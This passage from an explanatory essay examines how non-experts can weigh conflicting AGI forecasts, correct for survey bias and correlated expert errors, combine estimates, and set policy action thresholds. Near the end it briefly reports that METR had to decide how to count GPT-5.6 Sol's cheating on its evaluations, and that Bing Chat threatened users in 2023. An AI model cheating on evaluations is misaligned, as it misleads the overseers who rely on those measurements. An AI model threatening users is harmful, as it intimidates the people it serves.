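If the forecaster was accurate about how quickly AI took over real work, the reader might cut the chance of a false alarm (a forecast of near-term AGI when it isn't coming) from 20% to 10%. The likelihood ratio then rises from 3 to 6, and the reader ends with a 40% probability of near-term AGI. If the good record covers only benchmarks, the reader might cut the 20% to 15% instead, which gives a ratio of 4 and a probability of 31%. The right size for that cut is a guess, because nobody has yet followed the same forecasters from benchmark scores through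 to AI doing whole jobs.

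## Weighing experts who disagree

Most people who forecast AGI don't have a record long enough to judge, and forecasters with similar records can still give dates decades apart. A reader who can't follow the technical arguments has to decide how much weight to give each forecaster.

### Five things a layperson can check

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice who can't judge the subject can reasonably trust one expert over another when the two disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, ratings from qualified people (including degrees and jobs), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

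The experts' arguments are less useful to a novice than they sound, because the novice can't check most of the premises. But a novice can follow how a debate goes, and if one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether the answers are correct. Goldman warns against being impressed by speed and polish, which debaters and coached witnesses practise.

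Both sides did fairly well by this test in titotal's dispute with Lifland over the *AI 2027* model. titotal found real mistakes, and Lifland's team corrected some things and gave reasons for keeping others. Sutskever's "five to twenty years" can't be tested this way because he gave no argument for that range.

Credentials show that established people in a field think someone has mastered its methods, but no credential covers predicting when AGI will arrive. The title of superforecaster comes closest. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), most superforecasters earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency.

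Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. For example, few people can work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but people there will be able to see whether it happens. People will eventually be able to check AGI forecasts in the same way, but too late to help anyone choose between forecasters now.

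*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling the disputed question themselves, but argues that they should also stop trying to work out which expert to believe. This objection is strongest when a novice has to choose a single expert. Someone reading AGI forecasts can divide their trust among several forecasters, and weak evidence about who is reliable can still improve that division.

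### Five groups of forecasters

| Group | What they know best | How they come to be in it | What could bias them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Unreleased models and spending plans | They founded or rose within an AI company, and journalists quote them | Fundraising, recruitment, and the beliefs that led them to the job |
| AI researchers in surveys | Present methods and their faults | They published at a leading conference and answered an email | Optimism about their field, and little time spent on the question |
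| Superforecasters | Base rates and how to weigh evidence | They scored well on mostly political questions | Habits learned where big changes are rare |
| Users of forecasting platforms | AI news, though it varies widely | They signed up | Enthusiasm for AI, and sight of one another's forecasts |
| Specialist forecasters | Trends, models and earlier forecasts | They chose the subject and found funding | A small shared circle, and a reputation attached to a date |

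People's views about AGI affect whether they join most of these groups. Somebody who thought in 2015 that AGI was a century away had little reason to found a company to build it. A company leader can therefore be sincere about an early date and still belong to a group that would have expected one whatever the evidence. This selection also affects researchers, though more weakly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can do.

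An early poll shows how much the choice of group can matter. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed people from several conferences for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Most of those from a conference on the theory of AI did no technical work, and many distrusted claims of easy progress. Those from two AGI conferences thought the field should return to building general intelligence. The groups responded at different rates, so an average of all the answers would have depended partly on which group was more likely to respond.

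Forecasting platforms let anyone join, so the mix of users can change as well as their opinions. Forethought reproduces a graph from the careers group 80,000 Hours in which the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI falls from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year period. Some of that fall was surely a response to better AI, but some may have come from new users who joined because they were excited about AI, or from existing users who followed the crowd.

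### Who answers the surveys

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues, and about 15% replied. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, and that researchers from the four venues added that year held views much like those of researchers from the two venues in the 2022 survey.

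AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that researchers with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, so about one in ten of them did. This may matter, because Murphy and colleagues note that respondents to the 2016 survey had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations, and that such people were more optimistic about when human-level AI would come.

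With a 15% response rate, a survey's result could in principle be far from the true share. If half of those who replied expect AGI by some date, the share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the others agree, to 92.5%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is believable, since it would require 17,000 researchers to be unanimous, but a modest difference between those who replied and those who didn't is plausible. Busy people in well-paid industry jobs may be less likely to fill in a survey, and they may also know more about the newest systems.

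Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it. She has a point, because the surveyors randomised the wording of their questions, and one comparable survey got replies from only about 4% of those it contacted. Still, a large sample gives a more precise estimate of what respondents think without correcting any bias caused by people not replying.

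The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed fewer people and tried to get them to think harder about their answers. It listed computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, including highly cited authors, contributors to leading AI models and staff at think tanks. It also asked each person it invited to suggest two experts they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one monthly survey, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

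The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and adds prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. By Murphy and colleagues' counts, only roughly 7% of the experts on the lists took part, ranging from 11% of the policy researchers to 3.5% of the industry list. Of the 67 superforecasters the institute invited, 60 took part.

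The experts who joined differed from those invited in two ways that could affect their forecasts. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited.

To correct for this, the institute gives more weight to members of underrepresented groups and less to members of overrepresented ones. Suppose the experts with ties to effective altruism gave a 30% chance of some event and the rest gave 15%. The average would be 19% if the tied experts made up 28% of the panel, and 17% if they made up 14%. The real adjustment also covers age, experience, education and several other traits, and it did not change the institute's main results.

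Reweighting can't correct for unmeasured differences between experts who joined a panel and those who didn't. If staff at the top laboratories who expect AGI next year are too busy to join, giving more weight to their colleagues who did join won't recover the missing view. Several panellists also skip questions on which they have inside information. This is honest, but it removes the answers of some of the people who know most.

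Murphy and colleagues found little difference between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. All four groups expected much slower progress than the leaders of the big AI companies, who named dates between 2026 and 2029. So working in the industry doesn't by itself seem to lead people to forecast very early dates. Either the leaders know something that most people in the industry don't, or they are unusual people with unusual incentives.

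### What each side stands to gain

Funding can affect what experts conclude even when nobody lies. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that difference may be because companies chose to study their most promising drugs.

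AI companies need investors to pay for data centres years before those centres earn anything, and predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps them raise that money and recruit staff. However, some laboratories have an incentive to doubt that present methods will lead to AGI. Sutskever's claim that the field has returned to an "age of research" suits a small laboratory that can't outspend OpenAI on chips.

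Sceptics have interests too. Someone who has said for ten years that neural networks are a dead end will find it embarrassing to change their mind, and newspapers call them when they want a sceptical quotation. LeCun has founded a company to develop the kind of AI that he says today's systems can't become. He therefore has about as much at stake as the people he criticises, though that doesn't make him wrong.

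Specialist forecasters usually earn little directly from predicting an early date, but they depend on attention and on a few funders. A funder that worries about AI might prefer research that makes AGI look close. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a two-year grant of $1,071,000 to create the institute's panel, made under the funder's programme on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also paid for Davidson's and Muehlhauser's work.

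There is little sign that funding biased the panel's forecasts. They were far later than those of company leaders, and Narayanan, one of the best-known critics of AI risk forecasts, co-wrote its report. A reader should look for evidence of bias before dismissing a forecast because of who paid for it. Experts on every side have interests, so discounting everyone with a motive would leave no experts to consult.

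### Statements against interest

A forecast is stronger evidence when the forecaster had a reason not to make it. Suppose an AI company leader would say "AGI within five years" 90% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it weren't, because investors like to hear it. The likelihood ratio is 90/70, or about 1.3, which raises a 20% estimate only to 24%. If the same leader instead says that AGI is not coming within five years, the ratio is 10/30, and the 20% estimate falls to 8%.

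In July 2026 staff at AI companies signed a letter asking for the means to slow AI development. Many of them hold shares whose value depends on fast progress, so the letter is good evidence that they are sincerely worried. Daniel Kokotajlo gave similar evidence when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected refusing to cost him most of his family's wealth.

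Sincerity removes one reason to doubt a forecast, but a sincere forecaster can still be wrong. A letter about slowing down is also not quite a forecast. Someone might sign because they think AGI is two years away, or that it is fifteen years away and governments need most of that time to build the means to slow down. Others might be worried about harm from systems far short of AGI.

Signing a letter that asks for the means to slow down can also involve less sacrifice than it seems to. Signers give up less by asking than they would by slowing down, and they may win respect from colleagues who have already signed. If such a letter would appear 30% of the time when AGI was near and 20% of the time when it wasn't, seeing one would raise a 20% estimate that AGI is near to 27%. Those percentages are guesses, but a much larger gap would be hard to justify, since worried staff would probably write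 letters in both cases.

### When twenty experts count as two

Twenty experts who make the same forecast may not be much better evidence than one. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a novice has heard from the guru, the followers' agreement adds no evidence, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong.

He shows this with likelihood ratios. The combined ratio for two experts who agree is the ratio for the expert who spoke first, multiplied by a ratio for the other's agreement:

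(chance of agreeing if the claim is true) / (chance of agreeing if it is false)

The reader who moved from 10% to 25% had heard one forecaster give even odds, a forecast with a likelihood ratio of 3. If a colleague repeats the forecaster's views 80% of the time whether or not AGI is coming by 2031, the colleague's agreement has a ratio of 80/80, or 1, and the reader stays at 25%. A colleague who checks the reasoning might agree 80% of the time if AGI is coming by 2031 and only 40% of the time if it isn't. That agreement has a ratio of 2, which raises the combined ratio to 6 and brings the reader to 40%.

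Goldman says that an expert can gain some independence from a colleague by gathering separate evidence, or by listening to the colleague's reasons and looking hard for faults in them. A programmer who rebuilds the *AI 2027* model and still finds its dates reasonable provides some new evidence, while someone who read the scenario and found it convincing provides almost none.

Most experts fall somewhere between followers and independent witnesses. The correlation of their errors, r, measures how far they tend to be wrong in the same direction. If n experts are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent experts would:

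effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If 20 experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as accurate as the average of 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent experts. A correlation of 0.5 arises, for example, when half of the variance in each expert's error comes from a source they all share. Averaging more experts reduces the effect of their individual errors but not of the shared one.

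| Number of experts | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 2,778 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The last row uses the sample size of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. If researchers' errors correlate at 0.5, all 2,778 of them together provide about as much information as two independent experts, and surveying another 2,778 would add almost none.

Nobody can measure r for AGI forecasts until AGI arrives, but it is probably not small. Forecasters read the same benchmark results and the same few essays, and many know one another. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Even the institute's careful panel may become less independent over time, because members can compare their forecasts with everyone else's when the results come out.

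This also means a small group can outweigh a large one. Four experts whose errors correlate at 0.1 have an effective number of 3.1, which is higher than the effective number for the twenty experts in the example above. Goldman argues that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, a novice still shouldn't side with the creationists, because Goldman thinks they depend more heavily on their leaders. So we learn little from a headline such as "most experts think AGI is near" (or far) until we know how those experts reached their views.

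### Counting a trend twice

Experts' evidence overlaps with the reader's as well as with one another's. In the earlier example, a reader gave METR's time-horizon trend a likelihood ratio of 2 and moved from 20% to 33%. If this reader then hears the forecaster's even odds and applies the ratio of 3, they move to 60%. But if the forecaster relied mainly on the same trend, the reader has counted it twice.

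The right ratio for the forecaster is how much more likely their forecast is if AGI is coming than if it isn't, given the trend. If anyone who believed in the trend would have given even odds, the ratio is 1 and the reader's estimate stays at 33%. If the forecaster also knows something useful about how AI performs on real projects, the ratio might be 1.5, which raises the estimate to 43%.

Double-counting evidence is easiest with a list of sources. A reader might count METR's graph, a published model that extends the graph, a forecaster who relies on the model, and a survey of people who have read the forecaster as four pieces of evidence, when they are closer to one. Sceptics can make the same mistake by counting a study of disappointing productivity and three economists who cite it as separate evidence.

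It helps to ask forecasters what they would say if they had never seen the horizon trend. An expert who would still give 30% has other reasons, and a reader can ask about those. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also helps, because its members explain their forecasts in writing and answer questions about separate parts of the argument. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey in which they forecast how AI would affect AI research itself. A reader who already trusts the horizon trend learns more from those forecasts than from another predicted date for AGI.

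### Combining three forecasts

Suppose the invented forecaster, who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, meets an AI researcher who gives it 20% and an economist who gives it 5%. All three accept the 200-task test. A reader with no reason to prefer any of them could take the average:

(50% + 20% + 5%) / 3 = 25%

The reader could instead convert the probabilities to odds, which are 1, 0.25 and about 0.053, and take their geometric mean. Their product is 0.0132, and its cube root is 0.236, which corresponds to a probability of 19%. The median probability is 20%.

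Averaging the probabilities makes most sense if the reader thinks that one of the three experts understands the situation, but the reader can't tell which. Each expert's figure, such as 50% or 20%, then has a one-in-three chance of being right. The geometric mean of the odds suits experts who are all estimating the same thing with random error, and who are as likely to give double the right odds as half the right odds.

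The average and the geometric mean differ most when one expert is extremely confident. If the economist says 0.1% instead of 5%, the average barely moves, from 25% to 23%, but the geometric mean drops from 19% to 6%. If the economist says zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the other experts say. A reader who suspects that the economist is overconfident should prefer the average.

An advantage of the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether the reader combines the forecasts before or after the experts adjust them for shared evidence. If all three experts learn of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the result is 32% either way. With the average, combining first gives 40% and combining afterwards gives 37%.

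Both methods go wrong when the experts hold different pieces of evidence. If two people each start at 10% and privately find independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, both will say 25%, and any average of their forecasts will also be 25%. But their combined evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9, which would bring someone from 10% to 50%. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with averaging their panel's distributions, citing earlier work that found combining well-calibrated forecasts this way produces badly calibrated ones.

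AGI forecasters probably share too much evidence for this correction to be large. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) reviews the large literature on how to combine expert forecasts, and Murphy and colleagues interpret that literature as showing that a simple median does quite well in most settings. AI Impacts instead fits a curve to each researcher's answers and averages the curves, so its 50% date is where the average curve crosses 50%.

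The choice of experts usually affects the combined forecast more than the formula does. If a second company forecaster also says 50%, the plain average of the four rises from 25% to 31%. If the two company forecasters' errors correlate at 0.5, together they count as about 1.3 people, and the weighted average is 27.5%. Whoever selects the panel could produce almost any average by choosing whom to invite, for example ten people from the same company and one economist.

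### Weighting experts by test questions

The statistician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts that doesn't depend on their fame. Each expert first answers test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows but the expert doesn't. The experts give a range for each answer, for instance a value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a value they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

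Cooke's method scores experts on whether the true answers fall inside their ranges as often as they should, and on how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose ranges are badly wrong get no weight. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities, and 8 of the true values fall outside. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 2,400 tries, so this one would have almost no influence on the result, however narrow the ranges were.

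In the running example, if test scores gave the forecaster 60% of the weight, the researcher 30% and the economist 10%, the combined estimate would be 37%. If the forecaster's and economist's weights were swapped, it would be 14%. Weighting can therefore make far more difference than the choice between an average and a geometric mean.

Weighting experts by their performance has a good record in fields such as engineering and public health. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) found that it gave more accurate predictions than weighting experts equally, though Cooke developed the method and is not a neutral judge of it.

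Suitable test questions for AGI are hard to find, since accuracy about benchmarks isn't yet a good guide to whose AGI date to believe. The institute plans to examine whether its panellists' short-term accuracy is related to their long-run views. With five or six questions a month for at least three years, it should eventually have enough results to calculate useful weights, at least for questions about AI a few years ahead. Until then, a reader who gives one expert three times the weight of another is mostly relying on judgement.

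### Whether disagreement calls for a broad forecast

Toby Ord argues that most people should respond to lasting disagreement between experts by adopting a broad distribution over arrival dates rather than trying to pick the best forecaster. To be confident of a narrow range, a reader would have to think the experts outside it are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly. But when two equally capable people disagree, each sees it more clearly about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody is in a good position to judge all of their insights.

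Ord adds that the experts' own distributions are mostly broad already. In all the leading estimates that Epoch AI summarised in 2023, at least 50 years separated the date by which AGI had a 10% chance of arriving from the date by which it had a 90% chance. Ord thinks it would be reasonable to mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, another specialist forecaster. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's dates have since moved towards each other, Kokotajlo's later and Erdil's earlier, so a reader who had mixed them would have anticipated the direction of both changes.

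One objection to giving disagreeing experts equal weight is that some have better arguments or better records, and splitting the difference with someone who is badly wrong makes a forecast worse. Creationists and biologists have also disagreed for a long time, and nobody should give their views equal weight. Ord anticipates this objection and points out that AI experts on both sides have changed their predicted dates as evidence came in, which people who ignore evidence don't do.

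The reply is right about weights, but weighting experts unequally narrows a forecast less than one might expect. Suppose one expert is certain that AGI will arrive between the start of 2028 and the start of 2033, and considers every date in that range equally likely. Another is certain that it will arrive between 2045 and 2065.

| Trust in the expert with early dates | Middle date | 80% interval |
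|---|---|---|
| 50% | Anywhere from 2033 to 2045 | 2029 to 2061 |
| 80% | 2031 | 2028 to 2055 |
| 95% | 2030 | 2028 to 2032 |

Raising trust in one expert from 50% to 80% changes the middle date a lot but still leaves an interval of more than 25 years. The interval becomes narrow only when the reader is more than 90% sure of having chosen the right expert. A novice judging by debates, motives and short records can't reasonably be that sure, so Ord's conclusion holds unless the arguments for one side are overwhelming.

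However, Ord's argument applies only to experts who are forecasting the same event. Combining forecasts based on different definitions of AGI produces a broad distribution that doesn't describe any single event.

A broad distribution also doesn't have to mean a low probability for 2031. Ord calls Kokotajlo's distribution broad too, and it gives at least even odds by the end of that year. The invented forecaster can accept everything Ord says about disagreement and still give even odds, if the other half of the probability extends well past 2050.

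## Deciding how sure one must be before acting

Combining the three invented experts' forecasts gave a 19% to 25% chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2031. That range may be precise enough to act on, because someone deciding whether to pay for a precaution only needs to know whether the probability is above or below a certain level, which depends on the precaution.

### The action threshold

A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that loss. Its action threshold, the probability above which it is worth the cost, is therefore:

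action threshold = cost / loss prevented

Suppose a ministry is considering a measure that costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £20 million if AGI arrived by the end of 2031. The threshold for acting is a probability of 1/20, or 5%. At 19% the measure prevents an average loss of £3.8 million, and at 25% an average of £5 million, so it is easily worth the money. If another measure costs the same but would prevent a loss of only £1.5 million, its threshold is 1/1.5, or 67%. Even at 25% it prevents an average loss of only £375,000, so the ministry should turn it down.

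The forecaster who says 50% would make the same two choices. The economist who says 5% would also reject the measure that prevents 1.5, and would be indifferent to the other. Their estimates of the likelihood of AGI differ tenfold, yet they barely disagree about these two measures. They would disagree about a measure that costs 1 and prevents 3. That measure has a threshold of 33%, so only the forecaster would adopt it. A ministry should therefore work out its thresholds before it pays anyone to refine the forecast.

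### Measures that may fail, or that can wait

A measure that works only half the time prevents half as much loss on average, which doubles its threshold. A measure that can be reversed has a lower threshold. By renting equipment instead of buying it, for example, the ministry might recover nine tenths of the cost if AGI doesn't arrive. Other measures, such as better defences against hackers, may be worth most of their cost whether or not AGI arrives.

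| Measure costing 1 | Threshold if it prevents 20 | Threshold if it prevents 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always works, and the money is gone | 5% | 67% |
| Works half the time | 10% | Never worth it |
| Nine tenths of the cost comes back if AGI doesn't arrive | 0.5% | 17% |
| Other benefits cover nine tenths of the cost | 0.5% | 7% |

The 17% threshold comes from weighing a gain of 0.5 if AGI arrives against a loss of 0.1 if it doesn't, which balance when the probability of AGI is 0.1/0.6. A forecast of 19% fell short of the earlier 67% threshold, but it is enough to justify the measure once the ministry can reverse it with little loss. Redesigning a measure is often easier than settling when AGI will arrive.

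Waiting can be better than acting if the ministry will soon know more. The hypothetical forecaster's test, which uses 100-hour company projects, is due by the end of 2027. It would raise a reader's estimate from 20% to 33% if AI passed and lower it to about 8% if AI failed. Based on the percentages used earlier, AI has a 48% chance of passing.

Suppose a measure costs 1 and prevents 6. If the ministry buys it now, the average gain is 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 0.2. If it waits and buys only after a success, it gains 6/3 − 1 = 1 in 48% of cases and nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.48. Waiting is better if the measure would work just as well a year later. If the delay means the measure would prevent only 4, the average gain from waiting falls to 0.16, and the ministry should buy it now.

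The ministry has no reason to wait before buying the measure that prevents 20. Even after a failed test, the probability would be about 8%, above the 5% threshold, so the ministry would still buy the measure, but a year later.

### How serious a mistake would be

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that scientists face the same kind of decision. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists who accept one have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wrote that we would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to be that they wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether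 they had ever consciously asked themselves that question.

On this view, people who demand scientific certainty before anyone prepares for AGI may be using a standard meant to prevent a different kind of mistake. A journal that publishes a false result misleads other researchers, so its editors have good reason to be strict. But for the ministry's first measure, a missed warning is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

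In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, agreed that the stakes matter but concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it very likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be good enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys, but not for a doctor inoculating children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis for both of them will give one of them the wrong answer. The strictest standard doesn't solve this, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey thought scientists should instead report a probability and let the doctor and the vet decide.

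Forecasters who publish a full probability distribution already let readers apply their own thresholds for acting. A probability of 20% is useful both to a ministry that acts at 5% and to a company that acts only at 67%, whereas a verdict that AGI "is near" would mislead one of them.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that physics textbooks present the laws of electromagnetism without giving their probabilities.

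People who distrust probabilities sometimes ignore them and plan for the worst case. Jeffrey discusses a formal version of this, the minimax rule, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, the ministry would buy even the measure that prevents a loss of 1.5, because a certain loss of 1 is better than a possible loss of 1.5. It would do so even if the chance of AGI arriving by 2031 were one in a million. Jeffrey thinks the rule is extremely pessimistic as a general policy. He accepts that maximum caution is sometimes right, but says we have no account of when it is.

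Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists can't leave all these judgements to others. The public treats what scientists say as authoritative, and scientists make some of the important choices before they have any result to report. For example, researchers testing whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals must decide how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals counts as an effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers, and only a better experiment can reduce both. An official who sees only the conclusion can't correct for the standard the researchers chose.

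METR faced a similar choice when it decided how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. It published all three resulting time horizons and let readers choose between them.

In a later book, quoted in *Inductive Risk*, Douglas tells scientists to weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly". A forecaster who believes 10% could easily misapply this advice by reporting 20%, on the grounds that missing a warning would be terrible. If the ministry then sets a low threshold for the same reason, the forecaster and the ministry have together counted the stakes twice. Douglas doesn't recommend this, since she agrees with the philosopher Carl Hempel that a value judgement is never evidence for a hypothesis. Forecasters should therefore report the probability they believe, as Jeffrey wanted, but also explain the choices behind it.

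### Waiting for the experts to agree

Karnofsky describes a sceptic who finds claims about transformative AI too wild and worries that only a small, insular group discusses them. The sceptic wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached a consensus like the one on climate change. Karnofsky has some sympathy for this view but thinks waiting would be a mistake.

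His main reason is that there may not be time. He fears that AI could be like a slower Covid-19 pandemic with higher stakes, where the best analyses point to something big, institutions aren't used to dealing with it, and every extra year of action is valuable. He also asks readers to imagine that greenhouse gas emissions had only recently started to rise and that climate science didn't exist. Waiting decades for the field to develop before trying to cut emissions would be a very bad idea.

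Karnofsky adds that a claim gets more criticism when more people take it seriously, so waiting for that criticism may prevent it. And people who always wait for a consensus will never be among the first to act on an important problem.

Karnofsky's argument about time has become stronger since 2021. Hundreds of experts now forecast AI regularly for the Forecasting Research Institute, but forecasters still disagree by decades, and they may not agree that AGI is close until it is obvious. His point about acting early is weaker, because it applies to every alarming idea that lacks a consensus, and many of those ideas are wrong. He partly deals with this by telling people to look hard for flaws first. A lack of consensus can be a good reason to lower the probability, but the ministry should then compare the lower figure with its threshold instead of automatically doing nothing.

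### Reasons a state can defend in public

Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a higher standard than private decision-makers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials need reasons they can explain to the public, especially when a policy requires large sacrifices, and much larger ones from some people than from others. For example, restricting the open release of AI models requires people who benefit from those models to make a sacrifice because of a speculative risk. They put the burden of proof on those who want such restrictions.

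The threshold formula compares only total costs and losses, so it doesn't account for who pays. At a probability of 20%, a measure that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20 passes whether the ministry pays for it or forces a few small software companies to pay. Those companies could reasonably ask where the 20% came from, and an average of three experts' estimates would be a poor justification.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against calculations that involve enormous losses. If the loss is a million times the cost, the threshold is one in a million, and nobody can tell whether the probability of an unprecedented event is above or below that. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational, because disbelief would risk an infinite loss. The threshold formula is therefore much more useful for ordinary losses than for human extinction.

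Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about extinction, and they are less strict about forecasts of AI milestones. They think it matters less whether every reasonable person finds a forecast justified when governments use it for lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for economic disruption. They prefer policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that policies should also help if the risk is high. The reader also asked, fairly, how Narayanan and Kapoor could call the forecasts unreliable and still predict that restricting AI would probably increase the risk.

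Karnofsky and these critics could still agree that a ministry should start by spending part of its own budget on planning for AGI. Planning doesn't restrict anyone, so the ministry can act on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban.

Governments can also make rules that produce better evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get, partly because companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on the 2023 incident in which its Bing Chat threatened some users. Casper and colleagues want governments to start with rules that help people identify and study the risks of AI.

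Casper and colleagues point out that industries have often called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Such examples are selective, because people remember the delays that did harm better than those that prevented a bad law. AI also differs from tobacco because some of the companies facing regulation are predicting the most dramatic changes. But the case for disclosure doesn't depend on the comparison. Even the 17 researchers whose article Casper and colleagues criticise, who want strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, call for incident reporting.

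The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society vulnerable to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which describes the dilemma without recommending any policy. It says AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

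*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took up the same dilemma from the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which describes two approaches that may ease it. Some companies and governments are planning safeguards that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. The second approach moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer.

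### False alarms and late starts

If a ministry acts on accurate 20% forecasts, about four in five of its precautions will look unnecessary afterwards because the event didn't happen by the deadline. A forecaster who gives five independent 20% warnings has about a one-in-three chance of seeing none of them come true (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%), even if every estimate was right.

If a named year passes without incident, the public may dismiss both the people who named it and others who share their concerns. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord expects some of the people who warned about AI to lose credibility in 2027, because so many people took the *AI 2027* scenario for a firm prediction.

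The ministry can include this loss in its calculation. If a false alarm adds a credibility loss of 1, the threshold for the measure that prevents a loss of 20 rises from 5% to 9.5%, still well below 19%. The ministry can also reduce the damage to its credibility by publishing its estimate and threshold beforehand, so people can see it never promised AGI by 2031.

To illustrate the opposite mistake, Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Since the experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt, the mayor carries on as if it won't. Ord fears that many ministers will do the same with AGI and believe whichever credible date they prefer. The mayor should at least prepare an evacuation plan, because that costs very little compared with losing the town. Moving everyone out for the whole year would cost much more and might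 not be worth it at 20%.

Ord thinks that the date of AGI probably won't be clear until AGI has arrived or is about to, when only hasty and ineffective responses will be possible. Some ministers may prefer to wait for a clearer date, but that amounts to choosing those responses.

### A plan with triggers

A ministry can reduce both kinds of mistake by deciding now what it will do if particular things happen. Suppose it starts with a 20% estimate for AGI by the end of 2031 and is considering three measures, each costing 1:

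- A small team to test AI systems and draft emergency laws would prevent a loss of 20, so its threshold is 5%.
- A retraining programme for office workers would prevent a loss of 4, so its threshold is 25%.
- A reserve fund for a sudden fall in tax revenue would prevent a loss of 2, so its threshold is 50%.

The ministry sets up the team immediately and chooses two tests to decide the rest. By the end of 2027, AI must complete half of the 100-hour company projects. By the end of 2028, an AI that has done a series of fifty related jobs must do the fiftieth clearly better than a fresh copy does. The ministry keeps the earlier estimates of 80% and 40% for the project test. It gives AI a 60% chance of passing the learning test if AGI is coming by 2031 and 20% if it isn't.

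| Result | Estimate for AGI by the end of 2031 | What the ministry does |
|---|---|---|
| No results yet | 20% | Runs the team |
| AI passes the project test | 33% | Starts the retraining programme |
| AI passes both tests | 60% | Adds the reserve fund |
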